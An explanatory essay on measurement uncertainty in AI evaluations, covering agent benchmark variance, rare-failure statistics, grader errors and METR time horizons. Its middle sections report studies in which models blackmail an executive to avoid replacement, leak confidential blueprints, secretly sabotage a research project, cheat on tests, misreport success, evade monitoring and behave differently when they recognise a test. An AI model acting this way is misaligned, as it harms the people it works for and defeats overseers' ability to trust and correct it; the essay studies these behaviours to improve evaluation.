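An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as file search, may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers usually give it one attempt at each task and publish the resulting score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 real software problems. The best and worst of a set-up's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, while many papers report improvements of only two or three points.

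The variation persisted even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the likeliest next token, because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. In one pair of runs, an agent produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The two phrases led to different first commands, and only the second run fixed the bug. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more consistent, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure.

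With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that researchers need about 9 runs of each agent to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect one point. Repeating the runs doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. One of their agents solved 31.4% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The standard error formula, which also accounts for the choice of tasks, gives 2.1 points for a single run of that agent.

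Scores vary much more between runs for some systems than for others. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose software faults, three passes of the same agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% with a weaker model. With a stronger model, an agent's passes differed by at most 4.5 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use images and tools, found standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 points over three full runs of two models, and the models' ranking never changed. When an AI judge graded the same recorded attempts three times, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, so a score can change even when the agent's behaviour is fixed.

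*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one configuration beat another by 0.054, and by 0.300 on a single task. The scoring code reported three decimal places, but nobody had repeated the run to see whether the lead would recur.

An average score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent produced overall scores with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet for 16 of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. These changes largely cancelled out in the average, so the steady score is reassuring for ranking agents but not for relying on this one to complete any of those 16 tasks.

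Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different verdicts (refusal, partial help or compliance) in different runs. This share also depended on which AI judge gave the verdicts. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 32% with one judge (interval 29.0% to 35.1%) and 27.3% with another (interval 24.4% to 30.3%). Neither interval includes the other judge's estimate, because each accounts only for uncertainty from sampling prompts.

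Whether this instability matters depends on how many attempts people get. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The last figure matters most to someone who relies on the agent every day. A person seeking forbidden instructions can keep trying, and if a model refuses a request nine times out of ten, with each attempt independent, ten attempts give them a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

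### The rule of three

If testers see no failures in *n* trials, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

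For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Two hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at a million trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below one in a thousand | 3,000 | About 4 minutes |
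| Below one in a million | 3 million | 3 days |
| Below one in a billion | 3 billion | About 8 years |

Even a system that meets the requirement may not pass such a test. If its true failure rate is one in three million, three times better than the one-in-a-million claim requires, it still has only a 37% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 28 million. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

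### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Aircraft software engineers met this problem decades ago. A common requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that one copy of such a system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. Even with ten thousand copies running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

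Extrapolating from the failures found during debugging didn't make the method practical. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the required level, about three in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) per input. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that a line fitted to six points holds over another eleven orders of magnitude.

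Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. If two safety checks each miss one dangerous case in a thousand and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if the second check misses a tenth of the cases that the first one misses, both miss one in ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer to handle. Measuring how often rare failures coincide takes as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

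They also asked what an observer should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If the observer begins with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify only even odds on a thousand more.

Prior knowledge can raise those odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for one simple kind of prior, earlier evidence counts like failure-free hours already completed. An observer who credits the system with a million such hours and then tests it for a thousand without failure should expect even odds of it surviving another 1,001,000 hours, which is 0.1% more than before the test. A good record with similar products gives only limited support for a strong prior.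 After ten successes in ten projects, an observer with no initial opinion should put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12, even if the projects really are alike.

Testing a chatbot can be much quicker than testing a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but process them quickly in a test. A developer can run thousands of artificial conversations at once, so three million trials without a failure are feasible, although the result still depends on whether the tests resemble real use.

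Large tests also require a reliable grader. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back at the earlier paper, that cheap computing had made long tests easier, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking of answers now mattered more. Suppose an AI grader that misses half of all real failures checks three million conversations and finds none. The 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is then two in a million, instead of the one in a million that a perfect grader would give. If the grader also wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, people will have to read about 300 transcripts to confirm that none contains a failure.

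Littlewood and Strigini defend putting probabilities on design faults, though some engineers they respect think the numbers invite self-delusion. They argue that a calculation is useful if it reveals weak grounds for confidence, and that people who reject probabilities still need some way to compare safety practices. How low a failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the confidence they want. Littlewood and Strigini correct readers who attribute to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

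### Forecasting rare behaviours

Testers can sometimes learn more from a trial than whether the model failed. A model that refuses a request may still have had a small chance of complying, and developers can often calculate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures in deployments far larger than their tests.

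The method focuses on the most dangerous queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which approximates the highest probability in a set of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln *Q*(*n*) follows a power law for large *n*, so it shrinks by the same factor whenever *n* grows tenfold. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

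Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of *e*⁻¹⁶, or one in 9 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of *e*⁻¹², or one in 160,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 16 to 12, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 9 and then 6.75, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is *e*^−6.75, or about one in 850. Small measurement errors grow in the forecast. If the second measurement had been one in 270,000, the forecast would have been one in 2,100.

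To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecast the worst cases from small subsets and compared the forecasts with the rest. In extrapolations from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases with their method, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

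These forecasts are usually accurate to within an order of magnitude. They can do better than the rule of three because they use the size of each small probability, but they add model error because the power law might fail beyond the tested range. The largest test covered a factor of about a thousand, far less than the gap between a few thousand test queries and the billions that a popular service receives. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is sensitive to the particular test set because it uses ten data points, and that the forecasts have no uncertainty intervals.

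The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who studies the model and adapts would break that assumption. Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because calculating the chance of any useful answer requires many samples from each query. A smaller experiment that used repeated sampling correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. Another experiment found small errors for power-seeking and self-preservation, but it used multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

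### What incident reports add

Reports of failures in ordinary use provide another kind of evidence. One well-documented incident refutes the claim that a failure can't happen, and it may reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for. Developers can then recreate the circumstances and measure how often the model fails in them. But a list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on three quantities:

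reports = opportunities × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose a public database lists twelve cases in a year in which coding agents deleted files that users wanted to keep. If the cases are independent, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 21. Suppose also that the agents carried out between ten million and ten billion tasks, and that users reported between 1% and 50% of the deletions. The failure rate could be from one in 8,000 to one in 400 million. If the database lists 24 cases the next year, the agents may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used them twice as much or become more willing to report problems.

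Developers can narrow that range by publishing how many tasks their agents carry out. Twelve confirmed deletions in a hundred million tasks would put that year's rate at 12 per hundred million at least, and higher if some users didn't report deletions. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Engineers could check that limit because they had statistics from many switches in use.

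A record of failure-free operation applies to the version of the software that was run. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing one fault may introduce another, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. A company that retrains its model every few months may replace each version before it has run long enough to support a claim about very rare failures.

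## Whether an evaluation score measures alignment

In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In 96 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 90% to 98%, so sampling error is small. But that interval applies only to further runs of the same model with the same prompt and grader, and more runs can't establish whether the 96% measures alignment.

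### What the blackmail rate depends on

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) covers 16 models and enough variations to show how much the rate changes. In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests, while the executive and the replacement model had different priorities. Other versions removed the conflicting goal, the threat of replacement or both. A separate scenario tempted the models to leak confidential blueprints to a competitor that claimed to share their goal.

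| Scenario | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, with a conflicting goal and a threat of replacement | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| Blackmail, with only the threat | 86% | 66% | About 0% |
| Blackmail, with neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaking blueprints, with only the conflicting goal | 57% | 73% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 looks safer than Claude Opus 4 in the first row but less safe in the last. Results also depend on the prompt's wording. Instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the original prompt.

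The rate also depends on what the grader counts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, sorted the runs with the help of a simple text search. In one run, the model under test emailed the executive's wife about his affair, posing as an automated security alert. This was harmful but not blackmail, so a low blackmail rate doesn't imply a low rate of harmful conduct.

The figure applies to one version of one model. Claude Haiku 3.5 blackmailed in only 10% of runs, and Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to raise the rate for two Claude models, so another model's low rate may mean only that nobody searched for prompts that would lead it to blackmail.

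The experiment supports the claim that Claude Opus 4's safety training did not reliably prevent blackmail in a scenario where researchers had blocked milder ways for the model to protect its goal. The 96% blackmail rate applies to that scenario, not to everyone who tries to replace the model. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how common each situation is, as it did for the chatbot that deceived users more often in coding sessions, and the experiment did not measure this. If this scenario came up once in ten million conversations, it would add about one blackmail attempt per ten million. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use and did not expect these scenarios to be common.

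### Defining the thing measured

Psychologists faced this problem when they designed tests of intelligence and personality. They use the word "construct" for a quantity that can't be measured directly, and they developed checks for whether a test is a valid measure of one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of these checks to AI. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If a model's "honesty" score rises with its mathematics score, the honesty test may mostly measure general ability.

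The blackmail study allows a rough check of the first kind. Across the 16 models, the correlation between the rates in the first and last rows of the table is about 0.46, so either rate accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. This is weak evidence that the two rates measure a single trait called alignment.

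In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers handle validity in AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, an AI model narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often targeted disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the papers included evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

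Using easily available questions can make a score unintentionally misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

The review's own percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With that much disagreement, 47.8% is better reported as "about half." The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before most tests of AI agents.

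### Inferring motives from behaviour

An observer can see blackmail in a transcript, but scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, also requires a motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of those who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange and that the trainers were unconsciously cueing the signs.

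Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticize the scheming literature for relying on anecdotes, often lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. For example, if researchers tell a model both to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working, they may report that it resists shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert might also waver after reading that another is better. That experiment has the same structure, but nobody would describe its result as a threat to humanity.

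They also distinguish capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. In their view, the blackmail study shows that models can behave harmfully but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

The study's own variations address part of this critique. No model blackmailed anyone when the threat and the conflicting goal were both absent, so the behaviour was not random error. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell to about zero without the assigned goal, which suggests that it was following its instructions too single-mindedly. That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 4, which still blackmailed in 86% of runs with no assigned goal, but it may have been completing a story. Anthropic concedes that the prompts placed the important facts side by side and may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because it is there.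 Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the fictional firm's interests and suspicion of the set-up, but these causes can't be separated using the blackmail rates.

Researchers who build such scenarios defend them as existence proofs. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the blackmail study's lead author, says the team kept closing off harmless options but never told the models to blackmail anyone, and that the models could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, points out that the team presented it prominently as a stress test rather than as normal use.

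This is a good defence of the experiment, because showing that a behaviour can occur doesn't require representative trials. But a few clear cases are enough to show that, so the defence gives no reason to care whether the rate was 96% or 40%. José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who also spoke to Transformer, wants to know how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it. Answering those questions takes a different kind of study. Sören Mindermann, who also co-wrote the blackmail study, expects the field to need both quick exploration and more rigorous experiments.

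### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or real use. Over 500 runs, it called the scenario a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called tests and 55.1% of those it called real. The overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the runs without a verdict, compared with at least 86% when the model wasn't asked to decide.

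Whatever led the model to call a run real may also have led it to blackmail, so the gap between 6.5% and 55.1% doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference. Experiments that manipulate the belief are more informative, but the results of those from 2026 differ widely.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a test that gives models an opportunity to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing the internal signal of evaluation awareness did not increase measured self-preservation in either of the two models tested. Anthropic tried something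 similar on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, as thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, recounts.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's objective shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

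Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a related pattern in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities than when it wrote that they were testing its safety. Testers can't correct a score with a standard factor for evaluation awareness, because the effect ranges from undetectable to a factor of five and its direction varies.

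One remedy is to build the test from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which the new model continues recent user conversations that have been stripped of identifying details. This addresses both realism and coverage, though situations too rare to appear in the sample remain untested.

### Reading awareness from inside the model

Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognized a test, so they also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes that score whether a model's internal activity looks more like testing or real use. They rated each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real prompt as more realistic than a randomly chosen test prompt, where guessing would give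 0.5. For each of the six open models, the best probe scored above 0.7.

A high AUROC shows that the model represents the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that the difference affects its behavior. The correlation between the probes' readings and the awareness the models expressed in words never exceeded 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, so a tester who counted only explicit remarks would have concluded that these models almost never noticed.

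Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

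As cheema objects, the percentage of transcripts showing awareness leaves out both the direction and the size of its effect on misconduct. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts and awareness in 43%. Without awareness, the misconduct rate would still be 1% if awareness never changed whether the model misbehaved, but 44% if it prevented misconduct in every transcript where it appeared.

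### Errors by automated graders

Most large evaluations use an AI model to decide which transcripts count as failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

m = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a chatbot deceives users in 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90% of the deceptive conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The grader flags 90 of the 100 deceptive conversations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so the company reports a deception rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. About 92% of the flags are false.

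If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can solve the equation for *p*:

p = (m − f)/(s − f) = (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001

This recovers the true rate of 0.1%, but only because *f* is exact. If the company believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, it would get 0.21%, and if it believed 1.1%, it would get a negative number. To measure *f* with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about a million harmless conversations. Reading the 1,089 flagged transcripts would be much less work, but it would not reveal how many failures the grader missed.

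Human readers make mistakes too. When peralice skimmed the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed wrong. Closer reading showed that the numbers in the explanations didn't match those in the model's code.

Grader errors matter most for data from real use, where failures tend to be rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2% of them and evading monitoring in about as many. If the grader had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions for each behavior, the true rates would be about half as high. Lynch and colleagues say their error bars leave out errors by the AI judge.

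### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Some of these errors cancel when two models go through the same scenarios with the same grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on the automated audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, but better than Claude Mythos 5. This ranking is useful even though nobody knows how the audit's scores translate into rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

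As with OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol, a ranking of two models is easier to support than a ratio between their scores. In peralice's test, Fable 5.1 always cheated more than Fable 5.2, but it cheated 1.7 times as often when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark and 7.6 times as often when it did. Even a ranking may not hold on other tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on peralice's wider set of tests, but peralice's impression is that the two lie and exploit weak graders to a similar extent.

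Large differences between models are less likely to be the result of sampling or judging errors. Lynch and colleagues tested 12 models in a scenario where each worked on a fictional research project that it might object to, with 20 runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the project in 11 runs, another model did so once, and the other ten never did. The 95% interval for 11 out of 20 is 34% to 74%, and for 0 out of 20 it is 0% to 16%. The judge would have to misread a large share of the transcripts to erase that gap. The researchers had tuned the scenario on a few models, which might explain why others scored low, but Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models they tuned it on, and it never secretly interfered.

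## Time horizons and the pace of AI progress

How much harm a misaligned model could do depends partly on how much work it can complete. A model that can finish only five-minute tasks is unlikely to sabotage a research project in secret, but one that can finish month-long tasks might. METR measures this ability by time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

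A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

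### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The suite METR used in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

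The model then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure. A logistic curve relates the chance of success to the task's length:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. To find the horizon for another success rate *p*, set the equation equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

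t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is 12 × 1/4 = 3 hours. With a slope of 0.6, it is 12 × (1/4)^1.67, or about 1.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon a little over an hour.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, as Besiroglu and colleagues did for the Chinchilla equation. But METR resamples whole task families first, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the horizon each time. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the refitted horizons.

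These intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR (2026) reported that Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

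### Errors in a single model's horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation and examined how other reasonable choices would have changed the results for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the regularization error | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
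| Leave out the public tasks | Usually changes by 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Allow for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

Regularization is a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. METR's penalty grew with the square of the slope, β, so it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

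The logistic curve itself has a similar effect. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, it predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task only once in about 720 attempts. Real models fail easy tasks more often, so the fit flattens the curve. At a slope of 0.6, it predicts one failure in about 53. The flatter curve also falls to 50% at a longer task length, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at longer lengths. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

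About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Most of the drop came from a handful of optimization problems, which the model generally does well on. METR thinks the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

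METR is least sure about the error caused by noise in the task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks rated longest are probably rated that way because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of models that solve them. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. The result suggested that the horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25% to 40% lower. But this correction is very rough, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

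METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternative results fall inside the published intervals, but most of them also put the 50% horizon below the published estimate. For Opus 4.6, a range of roughly 5 to 12 hours covers the main alternatives. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes records the software's output but adds no further information about the horizon.

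### Why the slope is more reliable than the level

If METR's human testers all took twice as long as the professionals they represent, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would be unaffected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change the ratio between any two of them.

Even an error in one model's horizon does little damage over a long period. The doubling time between two models is

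doubling time = months elapsed / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

If a model from early 2019 had a horizon of one second, and Opus 4.5, released 81 months later, had one of 4 hours 49 minutes, the horizon doubled 14.1 times, or once every 5.8 months. Using the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 6.4 months, and using the upper end gives 5.0. An elevenfold uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon therefore changes the doubling time by less than 30%, and a line fitted to many models depends even less on any one of them. This is why METR's author regards the long-run slope as the important result and doesn't mind whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

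The argument is weaker for short periods. If the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, it doubles every four months. If the final figure is wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time could be three months or six. Errors that affect only the strongest models also change the slope of the line, much as faults in the smallest models changed the slope of the 2020 scaling law. The errors METR found in March are mostly of this kind. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that if the organization consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

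Estimates of the recent slope differ. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, or growth of 5 to 9.5 times a year. Both estimates are well above the original rate, so the evidence that growth has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate.

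### Growth curves that fit equally well

A doubling time describes the future only if growth stays exponential. The reanalysis fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, estimating the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each model. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. Three of them give these dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years:

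| Assumed growth | One month (average forecast) | 125 years (average forecast and 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic, which keeps accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

On the fourth curve, ability levels off and almost never reaches either length. Even if the right curve were known, the intervals would be too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

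METR defends the exponential because it fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. One of its staff also suggested that models from before 2023 would count against some of the alternatives. When the reanalysis added those models, the curves still fitted almost equally well. The data rule out straight-line growth and don't support growth slower than exponential, but they can't distinguish a steady exponential from a gently accelerating one. The choice between those two makes little difference over the next doubling or two, and METR's slope is a good guide for that period.

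The 80% horizons are even less certain. According to the reanalysis, METR's are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. METR staff replied that this variation already affects the shape of their curve, and the critic conceded that the reanalysis had misdescribed their method. For one recent AI model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave about 5 minutes for a task picked at random and 110 minutes for one of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built another statistical model of the same kind and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Given this disagreement, an 80% horizon is reliable only to within about an order of magnitude.

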